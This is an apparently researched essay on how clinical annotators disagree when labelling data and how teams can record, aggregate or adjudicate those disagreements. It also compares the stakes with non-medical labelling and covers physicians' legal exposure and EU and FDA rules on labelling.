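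A shared definition does not help much if people look at the data in different ways. In *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), specialists examined photographs of the back of the eye for signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. At an initial meeting they agreed on what counted as abnormal, including numerical cut-offs, but they still disagreed on the overall diagnosis for 39% of the images.

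A second meeting covered which colour filters to try on dim photographs and how to trace an edge blurred by a cataract. Disagreement on the overall diagnosis fell to 23%, and disagreement on each of the three separate signs fell by 11 or 12 percentage points. The specialists did not regrade the older images, so the before and after figures come from different photographs, and some of the later ones may have been easier to grade. Where graders still disagreed, the majority decided.

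The training set kept the old labels alongside new ones, while the validation and test images were all labelled using the refined procedure. If the early mistakes were random, they probably did little harm. But one aim of the second meeting was to stop people from mistaking poor contrast for a real defect, and that mistake always makes a normal layer look abnormal. The early labels may be one reason the finished model classified about a fifth of the normal nerve layers as abnormal, though many other things may have contributed.

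A version number beside each label would let a team train the model with and without the early labels and compare the results. The simplest way to record versions is to add a line for each new decision and never overwrite an old one, as in this invented extract.

| Report | Annotator | Label | Codebook version | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | Dr A | No pneumonia | 1.2 | 3 March | Says only "infiltrate" |
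| 417 | Dr B | Pneumonia | 1.2 | 4 March | "Infiltrate" suggests infection |
| 417 | Dr A | Pneumonia | 1.3 | 9 June | New rule: "infiltrate" counts |

The first two lines show a disagreement over one word, and the third shows how the team resolved it. If the team also keeps a list of what changed between versions, it can see that version 1.3 affects only reports with the word "infiltrate". Chung and colleagues' experience suggests adding a column for display settings.

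### Letting models find the weak entries

Experts have little time, and most records in a calibration sample turn out to be easy. He and colleagues tried to direct experts to the hard ones by having six language models from different companies apply an early codebook and checking where they disagreed. The data were from education, not medicine: two education researchers were labelling what tutors said in online mathematics lessons, using 29 kinds of tutoring move and a "none" category.

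The models labelled 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. For each one, He and colleagues calculated a disagreement score:

disagreement = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

Here *n* is the number of models, *p* is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum covers the labels chosen. The score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if all six differ. An even split between two labels scores 0.39, while a split of four, one and one scores 0.48. This ordering is a little odd for someone revising a codebook, since an even split points more clearly to one unclear boundary.

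A language model then rewrote the codebook with different kinds of help from the experts. To test each version, He and colleagues had the six models apply it to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled, and counted how often the models' combined answer matched the experts' label.

| Who revised the early codebook | Time per expert | Matches with experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 53.4% |
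| A language model alone | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed utterances and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts alone, over six months | about 300 hours, including annotation | 57.8% |

Asking experts to label 60 disputed utterances each and explain their choices worked best. The gain was largest for the labels on which the models had disagreed most, where the F1 score rose from 0.295 to 0.568. Asking experts to check a model's draft, which is probably what most teams would try first, barely helped.

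The comparison with six months of work understates the work behind the experts' three hours of input. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the experts gave that input after the six months were over and drew on everything they had learned. The test may also have been unfair to the experts' own final codebook, because they never revisited a label once they had agreed on it. Some of the 4,032 labels therefore predate rules in the final text, and a model that followed those rules would lose marks.

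Sending experts to disputed records, and asking for reasons, should carry over to clinical text such as X-ray reports, but the figures should not, because they come from one project with two experts. A hospital would also need models that it can run without sending patient records elsewhere. More seriously, the method finds only the weaknesses that make models disagree. If all six models read "infiltrate" as pneumonia, the score is 0 and no expert sees the report. The list of tutoring labels also hardly changed during the project, so the experiment does not show whether the method can reveal wrongly merged categories, which were the problem in the prompting project. The experiment also measures how well models follow a codebook, not how well clinicians agree when they use it.

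### When experts argue a case out

Many teams turn to adjudication for disputes that remain after calibration. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues studied it in sleep medicine in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019). A technologist divides a night's recording of brain waves and other signals into pieces, usually 30 seconds long, and labels each one as wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of three other stages, N1, N2 and N3. Two experts typically give the same label about 83% of the time.

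The researchers first recorded three certified technologists debating at a shared screen for 106 minutes. Most of the discussion concerned the official guidelines and whether a particular pattern was present. The technologists also joked about one another's grading style, and the group sometimes deferred to its most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. The researchers then built an online system in which experts could contest one another's labels without knowing who had made them.

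When experts met in person, some disputes ended without argument once someone changed the scale of the signals on the screen. Others ended when the group looked at the minutes before and after the disputed segment. Settling one segment occasionally settled several that followed, so the online system had experts review whole recordings.

In the full study, 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 cases. Schaekermann and colleagues found that the experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the guidelines each affected, in different ways, who disagreed and whether they could resolve the disagreement. They also found that adjudication can significantly change the measurements doctors take from a sleep recording to choose a treatment.

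Discussion can give an expert something they lacked, such as a better view or a reminder of a forgotten rule, but it cannot make a signal that lies between two sleep stages clearer. N1 is the brief transition between waking and sleep. *Dreem Open Datasets* (Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues, 2019) cites a large earlier study that found 63% agreement on N1, compared with 90.5% on REM sleep. Many disagreements about N1 would probably remain after discussion.

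Adjudicators can also record what kind of dispute they have settled. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists separately answer each of 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The questions ranged from whether someone was currently taking a drug to whether they qualified for a particular therapy. The two oncologists gave the same answer to 326 questions. The researchers dropped another 31, nearly always because both oncologists had found the record insufficient. A senior haematologist settled the other 143 and sorted them by the kind of dispute.

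| Kind of disagreement | Cases | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same thing | 56 | 39.2% |
| One oncologist made a slip that would not change treatment | 52 | 36.4% |
| The answers would have led to different treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 10 | 7.0% |
| Both were right, at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |
| Only one oncologist had answered | 8 | 5.6% |

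In 61 of the 143 cases, the oncologists had not disagreed about the patient, and a stricter answer format would have prevented most of these apparent disagreements. Only 12 of the original 500 questions produced a disagreement that mattered for treatment. A team that looked only at the 65% rate of direct agreement would have thought the disagreement was much more serious.

The classification depends on one person, who had also drafted the questions and saw both answers side by side. The settled labels also contained mistakes. When Moll and colleagues compared an AI system's answers with these labels, 115 differed. The haematologist judged the label wrong in 11 of these cases and both answers defensible in 39. Nobody made the same check where the system and the label matched, so more labels may be wrong.

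Experts' discussions of difficult cases are worth recording because they can help train the next group of annotators. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. Some participants saw only which difficult cases they had got wrong, while others also saw the experts' recorded discussions. Those who saw the discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better.

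### Counting votes and weighing voters

Adjudication is too expensive for most large datasets, so teams combine the labels by calculation. Majority vote works well when each annotator is usually right and their mistakes are unrelated. If three people are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five people it is right 94% of the time. The benefit shrinks on harder records. If three people are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time. If a record misleads most people, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

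Votes also need a rule for ties. Guillot and colleagues had five technologists label every recording in two public sleep datasets, and broke ties in favour of the technologist who had agreed most with the others on that recording. The reference labels that accompany the datasets come from a vote of only four of the five. For the 55 patients with sleep apnoea, the vote left out a technologist whose agreement score was 0.87, while three of the others scored 0.88.

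In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more careful method for when nobody knows the right answer. It builds a profile of each annotator's typical mistakes instead of giving everyone an equal vote. Suppose clinicians A, B and C each label the same 1,000 X-ray reports "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A labels 305 of them "pneumonia", and B and C label 185 each "pneumonia".

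The calculation starts with a rough guess, such as the majority vote, under which 215 reports show pneumonia. It then treats the guess as correct and counts how often each clinician was right. By this count, A finds 96% of the pneumonia reports, B and C find 68% each, and A raises false alarms on 13% of the other reports. The calculation uses these rates to update the chance of pneumonia for every report, then uses the new chances to update the rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

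Here they settle close to the following values. Pneumonia is present in 30% of reports. A finds 90% of it, B and C find 50% each, and all three raise false alarms on 5% of the other reports. For a report that only A labelled "pneumonia", the calculation compares two products:

if pneumonia is right: 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0675

if it is wrong: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316

The chance of pneumonia is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0316), or 0.68, up from 0.19 after the first round. The table gives the result for every pattern of votes.

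| Who said "pneumonia" | Reports | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 68 | Pneumonia | Over 0.99 |
| A and one other | 138 | Pneumonia | 0.98 |
| B and C, but not A | 9 | Pneumonia | 0.82 |
| Only A | 99 | No pneumonia | 0.68 |
| Only B or only C | 78 | No pneumonia | 0.19 |
| Nobody | 608 | No pneumonia | 0.01 |

The two methods differ on the 99 reports that only A labelled "pneumonia". Dawid and Skene's method labels them "pneumonia" because B and C each often miss cases that the other two both find, which suggests that they overlook cases.

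That conclusion assumes that every report has one right label and that, among reports with the same right label, the clinicians' mistakes are unrelated. The same 1,000 rows could have come from a team in which A counts any suspicious appearance, while B and C count only reports in which the radiologist comes closer to naming the illness. The calculation would then label 99 reports by A's definition and treat B's and C's answers as careless errors, although nobody had made a mistake. If B and C had instead copied from each other, their matching answers would make both look reliable. The method cannot detect either problem from the labels alone.

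### Modelling each scorer

Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, also built a profile for each annotator, using the same five-scorer sleep recordings. They trained a separate random forest to reproduce each technologist's labels from brain-wave and chin-muscle signals, rather than comparing the technologists with one another, and counted how often each forest confused one sleep stage with another. If a forest's "N2" labels matched the technologist's own well, that technologist's "N2" carried more weight. They then added up the five technologists' weights for each piece of the night to get the final label.

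Profiling scorers by sleep stage makes sense, because someone can be reliable on REM sleep and inconsistent on N1. Hoseini and colleagues report that models trained on the new labels scored higher in every comparison than those trained on the datasets' reference labels. With both kinds of signal, a random forest's accuracy rose from 84.95% to 86.07% for the healthy volunteers and from 84.48% to 86.04% for the patients.

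However, each model was scored against the same kind of labels it was trained on. The researchers had built the new labels to favour whatever a program could predict from these signals, so a higher score was likely whether or not the labels were closer to the truth. The profiles measure much the same thing as the learnability that Sylolypavan and colleagues used to choose their voters, and they have the same weakness. Hoseini and colleagues say that the profiles do not prove one scorer right and another wrong.

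Under the new labels, the F1 score for N1, the most disputed sleep stage, fell from 34.3 to 31.9 in the healthy group and from 14.1 to 6.5 among the patients. All five technologists had agreed on only 12% of the N1 pieces in the healthy group, compared with 65% for REM sleep. N1 makes up only about 6% of a night, so the loss is not visible in the overall figures. The new labels would not be an improvement for a doctor who wants to know how often a patient drifts between waking and sleep.

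### Keeping every label

A team can also keep the disagreement in the label. If three technologists label a piece of a sleep recording N1 and two label it N2, the team can store 0.6 for N1 and 0.4 for N2. Training then pushes the model's output for similar signals towards those values. A majority vote would label every such piece N1 and push the output for N1 towards 1.

The argument for storing the vote shares is strongest when a different panel might have voted the other way. Suppose 60% of all technologists would call a certain piece of a recording N1. A randomly chosen panel of five will still vote against N1 about 32% of the time. A single label then depends on who happened to be on the panel, while the stored shares at least show that the case was close.

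As a compromise, Guillot and colleagues kept one consensus label for each piece of the night but weighted it from 0 to 1 according to how many technologists had voted for it. Disputed pieces therefore count less toward a model's score. This is fairer to a model that matches the minority label, but it also means that a model can do poorly on N1 with little effect on its score.

Distributions need several labels per record, and three annotators can produce only four different shares, so the numbers are rough. They are also easy to misread. A value of 0.6 may mean that the record is ambiguous, that 40% of the panel made a mistake, or that 40% used a different definition. In the last case, the distribution preserves a misunderstanding that a short conversation could have cleared up. Ward staff also still need to know whether to raise an alarm, so somebody has to choose a threshold later.

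### Whether to seek consensus

People who favour consensus argue that most disagreement is error and that a patient has one diagnosis, and some good evidence supports them. In more than a third of the adjudicated cases in the myeloma study, the disagreement came from one oncologist's harmless slip. In their sleep study, Schaekermann and colleagues cite work on eye disease in which group discussion caught more cases than a majority vote did. Some of the disputes in the sleep study were not worth preserving, because they disappeared as soon as everyone saw the signal at the same scale.

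The other side replies that agreement does not make a label accurate, and that a group can agree by deferring to a senior member or wearing down a dissenter. Schaekermann and colleagues note that a vote can create an artificial consensus by ignoring the minority's reasons. When the breast pathologists in El Sheikh and colleagues' study met to discuss their slides, one clear majority flipped to the opposite view, and nobody could say which majority was right. The Glasgow consultants used the same scale in consistently different ways, and Sylolypavan and colleagues thought these differences might be clinically useful.

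Each side is right about some records. How a team should handle a disagreement depends on its cause, which the team can learn by asking the annotators or by having an adjudicator sort the disputes, as the haematologist did.

| Why annotators disagree | What suits it | The risk of doing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Several independent labels and a vote | Experts spend meetings correcting misclicks |
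| Different meanings | Agree on a definition, then re-label the affected records | A vote adopts the meaning with more supporters on the panel |
| Different views of the data | A standard display or a fuller record | People argue about something that only one of them can see |
| Different strictness | An agreed threshold, or scorer profiles if an outside test can check them | The label depends on who was on duty |
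| A record that lies between categories | Keep all the labels as a distribution | A near-tie enters the training data as a certainty |
| Different values | Report the opposing labels separately and leave the choice to whoever answers for the patient | The software applies one group's priorities without saying so |

A team should settle meanings before it calculates anything, because voting, scorer profiles and distributions all assume that the annotators were answering the same question. Before it sends records back for re-labelling, it should also check that the re-labeller is right more often than the existing labels.

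Whatever method a team picks, it should store each person's original label and the codebook version they used. The team can then later replace a voted label with a distribution of labels, or discover that an annotator never saw a particular version of the codebook.

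## How the stakes compare with collaborative data work outside medicine

Little of the advice about codebooks, calibration and adjudication is specific to medicine, and some of the evidence for it comes from chemists and education researchers. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues (2021) studied labelling teams that rely on domain experts and found three patterns in how they create ground truth: principled, iterative and improvisational design. Going by the names, the eye graders who applied a published definition used principled design, and the doctors who revised their rules as they labelled abstracts on prion diseases used iterative design. By the same reading, the engineer in the invented prompting project, who put parents' answers into "other", was improvising.

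In commercial labelling, annotators often have no say in what their labels mean. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on interviews with 24 annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. Clients turned their needs into instructions, and the annotators applied them. Miceli and colleagues conclude that the priorities of people higher up profoundly shape the labels, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed annotators' personal biases. They add that people at these companies came to treat the imposed categories as a technical matter.

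The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies and expected tensions over power to be more prominent among workers from vulnerable groups. Their findings may therefore overstate how much managers and clients control labels in other workplaces. The contrast with hospitals is still useful, because a consultant can tell an engineer that a category makes no clinical sense and expect an answer, while a data worker in Buenos Aires is several steps away from the client who wrote the category. Clinicians face limits too, since the intensive-care annotators could use only the labels that an earlier choice of sensor allowed.

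### What published papers say about their labels

Teams in every field often don't report how they made their labels. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 200 machine-learning papers published between 2013 and 2018, across the sciences and humanities. Each of 45 papers appeared to use labels that people had made specifically for that paper. The table shows how many of the 45 gave basic details.

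| Detail of the labelling | Papers that gave it | Papers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Who attached the labels | 26 | 19 |
| What instructions the annotators had | 23 | 22 |
| How many annotators took part | 16 | 29 |
| Whether more than one person labelled each item | 14 | 31 |
| How the annotators trained for the task | 7 | 38 |

These figures are old, and reporting may have improved. In the 2025 review of approved eye-image software, studies did not report the number of graders for nearly a third of 167 datasets, compared with about two-thirds of the 45 papers here. But developers who seek a regulator's approval have more reason to document their work, so the difference between the two figures does not show that reporting has improved.

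Geiger and colleagues also had to label the papers themselves, and their experience shows that labels can be inconsistent outside medicine too. Before they discussed their answers, all the annotators gave the same answer only 48% of the time on average, although most questions asked only whether a paper contained certain information. The team found that most disagreements happened because someone had missed a passage.

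### What it would mean for stakes to amplify the problem

The speech-therapy interview study claims that the same misunderstandings occur in other collaborative data work, but that the stakes of clinical work amplify them. All 13 interviewees worked on clinical projects, so the study had no non-clinical group for comparison.

High stakes could make labels more inconsistent, or they could make the same inconsistency more harmful. There is little reason to believe the first. If anything, high stakes should make teams more careful, though even that is hard to see in published papers. Geiger and colleagues checked whether papers made it clear if a person or a machine had produced the labels. About 70% of the 43 medical papers did so, compared with 79% of the 24 papers on language. The gap amounts to about four medical papers and could easily be chance, but medicine was not ahead. Many medical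 papers took diagnoses from patients' records without saying who had made them.

Greater harm from labelling mistakes is more plausible in medicine than in other collaborative data work, but it depends on who can check a label, how many people can supply one, how soon a mistake shows, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears the consequences. Medicine is not the worst case on every one of these factors.

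### Who can check a label

A project manager can look through a hundred product review labels in an afternoon and spot a misunderstanding, because almost anyone can tell whether a review is friendly. An engineer cannot do this with a hundred MRI scans without the training needed to tell whether a scan shows cancer. The difference is one of degree, since outsiders also struggle to judge a chemist's or a lawyer's labels.

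Doctors can sometimes check a label against a biopsy or what later happens to the patient. Many other fields have no comparable check. Geiger and colleagues describe a hiring model that Amazon built from managers' past decisions, labelling applicants by whether the company had hired them. Amazon scrapped the model after finding substantial gender bias. An employer cannot find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

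Clinical labels would also be safer if doctors noticed when software gave them a wrong one. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was wrong because the treatment worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

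| | Experiment 1: treatment works | Experiment 2: treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recover with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
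| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, among 30 patients with the "highly sensitive" label, the physicians treated about 27, and about 19 would recover. Among 30 with the other label, they treated about 17, and about 14 would recover. The wrong label therefore meant about five fewer recoveries in every 30 patients. In the second experiment, no patient missed a recovery, but physicians gave a useless treatment to more than half the patients. In a real hospital, that treatment might have replaced one that worked.

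The physicians could have discovered the mistake, but following the classification made that harder. In the first experiment, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had hardly any evidence of what happened without the drug. They also saw more recoveries in that group because they treated more of its patients, which made the classification look right. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so many may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

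This evidence concerns what happens after a wrong category reaches a doctor, not how the category came to be wrong. The researchers invented the categories, and no annotators had disagreed over them. The task was also artificial, since the physicians had no patient histories, no prior knowledge of the disease and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable under those conditions. Physicians on a real ward would know more, and some would have seen the drug fail before.

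The experiments also had no group that received the same classification from a human colleague, so they cannot show that the AI label made the difference. Medical training did not protect the physicians from relying on wrong categories, but the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so the experiments do not show that doctors are unusually trusting.

Training helps when doctors can use what they know. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. People with more clinical training were much less swayed by persuasive but wrong explanations, though still somewhat. Much of the difference from the other experiments may be due to primary care physicians being familiar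 with skin disease, while nobody was familiar with the disease in those experiments. Warnings about AI error can also help. In the experiments with invented tissue samples in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who were warned adopted less of the software's bias.

### How scarce the annotators are

An image-labelling company with 200 employees can have five people label every picture, but a hospital usually cannot do the same with consultants. If a team wants five labels on each of 1,000 records and each label takes two minutes, the work takes about 167 hours. Divided among 200 data workers, that is less than an hour each, but five consultants would each lose more than 33 hours that they would otherwise spend with patients.

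A shortage of expert labellers can hide disagreement, as in the Scottish discharge summaries, where a single junior doctor labelled the training set. But labellers are scarce wherever the work needs expertise, including outside medicine. The two education researchers who labelled tutors' remarks each spent about 300 hours on their project. Some clinical work, such as finding the word "fracture" in a report, doesn't need a consultant.

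### How soon a mistake shows, and whether anyone can undo it

Medical mistakes tend to become apparent, though often late. A patient with a missed brain bleed usually gets worse, and somebody orders another scan, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. In other fields, a mistaken label can prevent anyone from getting the evidence that would expose it. If a bank refuses a loan because software scored the applicant as risky, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

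The table compares four labels. The therapy label comes from the invented prompting project, and the others are simplified examples.

| Wrong label | How the mistake might come to light | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| "Prompt", for a parent who waited in silence | Someone watches the clip again | Yes, by re-labelling and retraining |
| "No bleed", for a scan that shows one | The patient gets worse within hours or days | Often not |
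| "Unsuitable", for a good job applicant | Perhaps never | Rarely, because someone else has the job |
| "Threat", for a joke on social media | The person who posted it appeals | Usually, by restoring the post |

The most harmful label in the table and the easiest one to repair are both clinical. The reverse mistake on social media, labelling a real threat as a joke, could do as much harm as a missed bleed.

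Whether evidence is delayed or missing matters more than whether the work is medical. Clinical labels can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would correct them, as happened in the experiments when physicians treated nearly every "highly sensitive" patient. Doctors who biopsy only suspicious-looking lesions learn little about the others. For any label, clinical or not, a team can ask whether decisions based on it will affect what the next version of the data contains.

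### Who pays for a wrong label

When a patient is injured, the doctor may take the legal blame, and disagreeing with software seems to increase that risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice trials with mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another case, a patient died after the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff.

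Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that about half of the jurors sided with the plaintiff when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed. Jurors judged the same mistake much more harshly when the AI had caught the bleed. When both had missed it and jurors learned what share of the AI's negative results were wrong, one-third sided with the plaintiff.

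A further study, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed, found that blame also depended on how the radiologist read the scan. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53% blamed one who read it twice. Reading every scan twice would use up some of the time that hospitals hope to save by buying the software.

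These were hypothetical cases, and real juries hear expert witnesses and long arguments, so the percentages are weak evidence about actual verdicts. But they suggest that disputed labels also carry a legal risk, which the researchers did not study. Suppose a model learned the wide definition of "pneumonia", which covers any suspicious appearance. It flags a hazy patch, and a doctor who reserves the word for patients with signs of infection decides that this patient does not have pneumonia. If the patient later dies, a jury may hear that the AI found pneumonia and the doctor disagreed. The model and the doctor may have interpreted the X-ray identically and differed only over the meaning of "pneumonia", because the doctor never saw the codebook that defined it for the model.

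The error rates that seem to protect doctors depend on the same codebook, as the rescored X-ray reports showed. A court that hears an error rate calculated under only one definition of pneumonia will not know how much that rate would change under another.

Legal pressure can also affect patients whose doctors never go to court. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told Bettelheim that clinicians might order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, which would raise costs and make patients anxious. A model that applies the label "pneumonia" too often could then lead to extra tests even if every doctor who sees its output doubts it.

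Doctors' organisations want others to share the liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In November 2026 the association also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. For labels, the useful disclosure would be the codebook and the method that produced the reference standard, because a doctor cannot otherwise tell what "pneumonia" means in the software's output.

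In hiring or lending, the person the label describes also suffers most of the loss from a wrong label, but may never learn that a label was involved. The manager who relied on the software seldom faces the kind of personal lawsuit that a radiologist does. The risk of being sued gives doctors a reason to question a product's labels before they use it, but also a reason to go along with a label they doubt.

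### Legal duties on labelling

The EU's AI Act sets labelling requirements for "high-risk" systems in general, not only medical ones. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the provision on data, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Developers must manage their training, validation and test data, including annotation and labelling, in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must also consider the assumptions behind the data, in particular what the data are supposed to measure and represent. For an X-ray model, that would include stating which meaning of "pneumonia" the labels follow.

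The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's summary above the article omits that qualification and says datasets must be free of errors, which no team with a disputed label could promise. The article sets no minimum number of annotators and does not mention agreement statistics or how to settle disputes. A developer could therefore comply with one careful annotator per record or with five.

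*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, changed the dates on which the high-risk requirements apply but not the wording on labelling. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. Software that sorts job applicants will therefore have to comply eight months before most AI medical devices.

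Medical devices could also end up with lighter duties under the Act than hiring software. Their manufacturers lobbied for the existing medical-device rules to cover AI in place of the Act. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that the May 2026 agreement exempted industrial AI but not medical technology. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices, such as some that manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk category. But the July amendment lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further, applying the Act to AI medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

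In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration addresses labels mainly through non-binding guidance. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific than Article 10. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard and, where clinicians supplied it, how they combined the clinicians' opinions and how much those opinions varied. These details would reveal a disagreement like the one among the Glasgow consultants, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

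### Differences of degree and of kind

Many clinical labels carry little risk. If a researcher uses software to count how many old X-ray reports mention pneumonia, a few mistakes will make the count slightly wrong but hurt nobody. The same mistakes could harm patients if the hospital later uses the labels to decide who gets antibiotics. The stakes depend on the decision that follows, so a team has to reconsider its codebook when it starts using a label for a new purpose.

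Labels outside medicine can also do serious harm. Geiger and colleagues name finance, hiring, welfare and criminal justice as areas where biased training data are especially worrying. One of their examples is a model that supposedly identified criminals from their faces. The photos of criminals were mugshots, while the others came from professional networking profiles, where people usually smile. Critics argued that the model had learned to detect smiles. Police who relied on it could have pursued people because they weren't smiling in a photo. The July 2026 EU regulation gives a less dramatic example, in which biased scoring of applications for public permits or licences keeps some groups from using public services.

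Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples is medical but involves no disagreement between experts. Developers in the United States used the cost of patients' care to label how ill they were. The resulting model was biased against African American patients, whose access to care has historically differed. Two annotators who read the costs from the same accounts would have agreed almost perfectly, but consistent labels would not have prevented this harm because the mistake was choosing cost as the measure of illness.

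Medicine therefore differs from other work only in degree in how scarce annotators are, how much expertise it takes to check a label and how long a mistake takes to show. All three vary as much within medicine as between medicine and other work. How far a mistake can be undone is also usually a matter of degree, although a death or a long imprisonment cannot be undone as a refused licence can.

Two other differences are closer to differences of kind, but neither cleanly separates medicine from other fields. Some labels record a fact that someone could in principle establish, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Others, such as "ready for discharge" or "suitable for the job", partly record a judgement about what matters, so no later test can prove them right. Labels also differ in whether acting on them removes the chance to find out that they were wrong. For example, a lender that refuses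 a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

The doctor's role may be the most distinctive part of clinical work, though other licensed professions have comparable duties. Software trained on the labels affects patients through a licensed doctor, who has a duty to overrule it when it is wrong and may be sued for doing so. A misunderstanding between two annotators can therefore become a doctor's legal problem long after the labelling project has ended.
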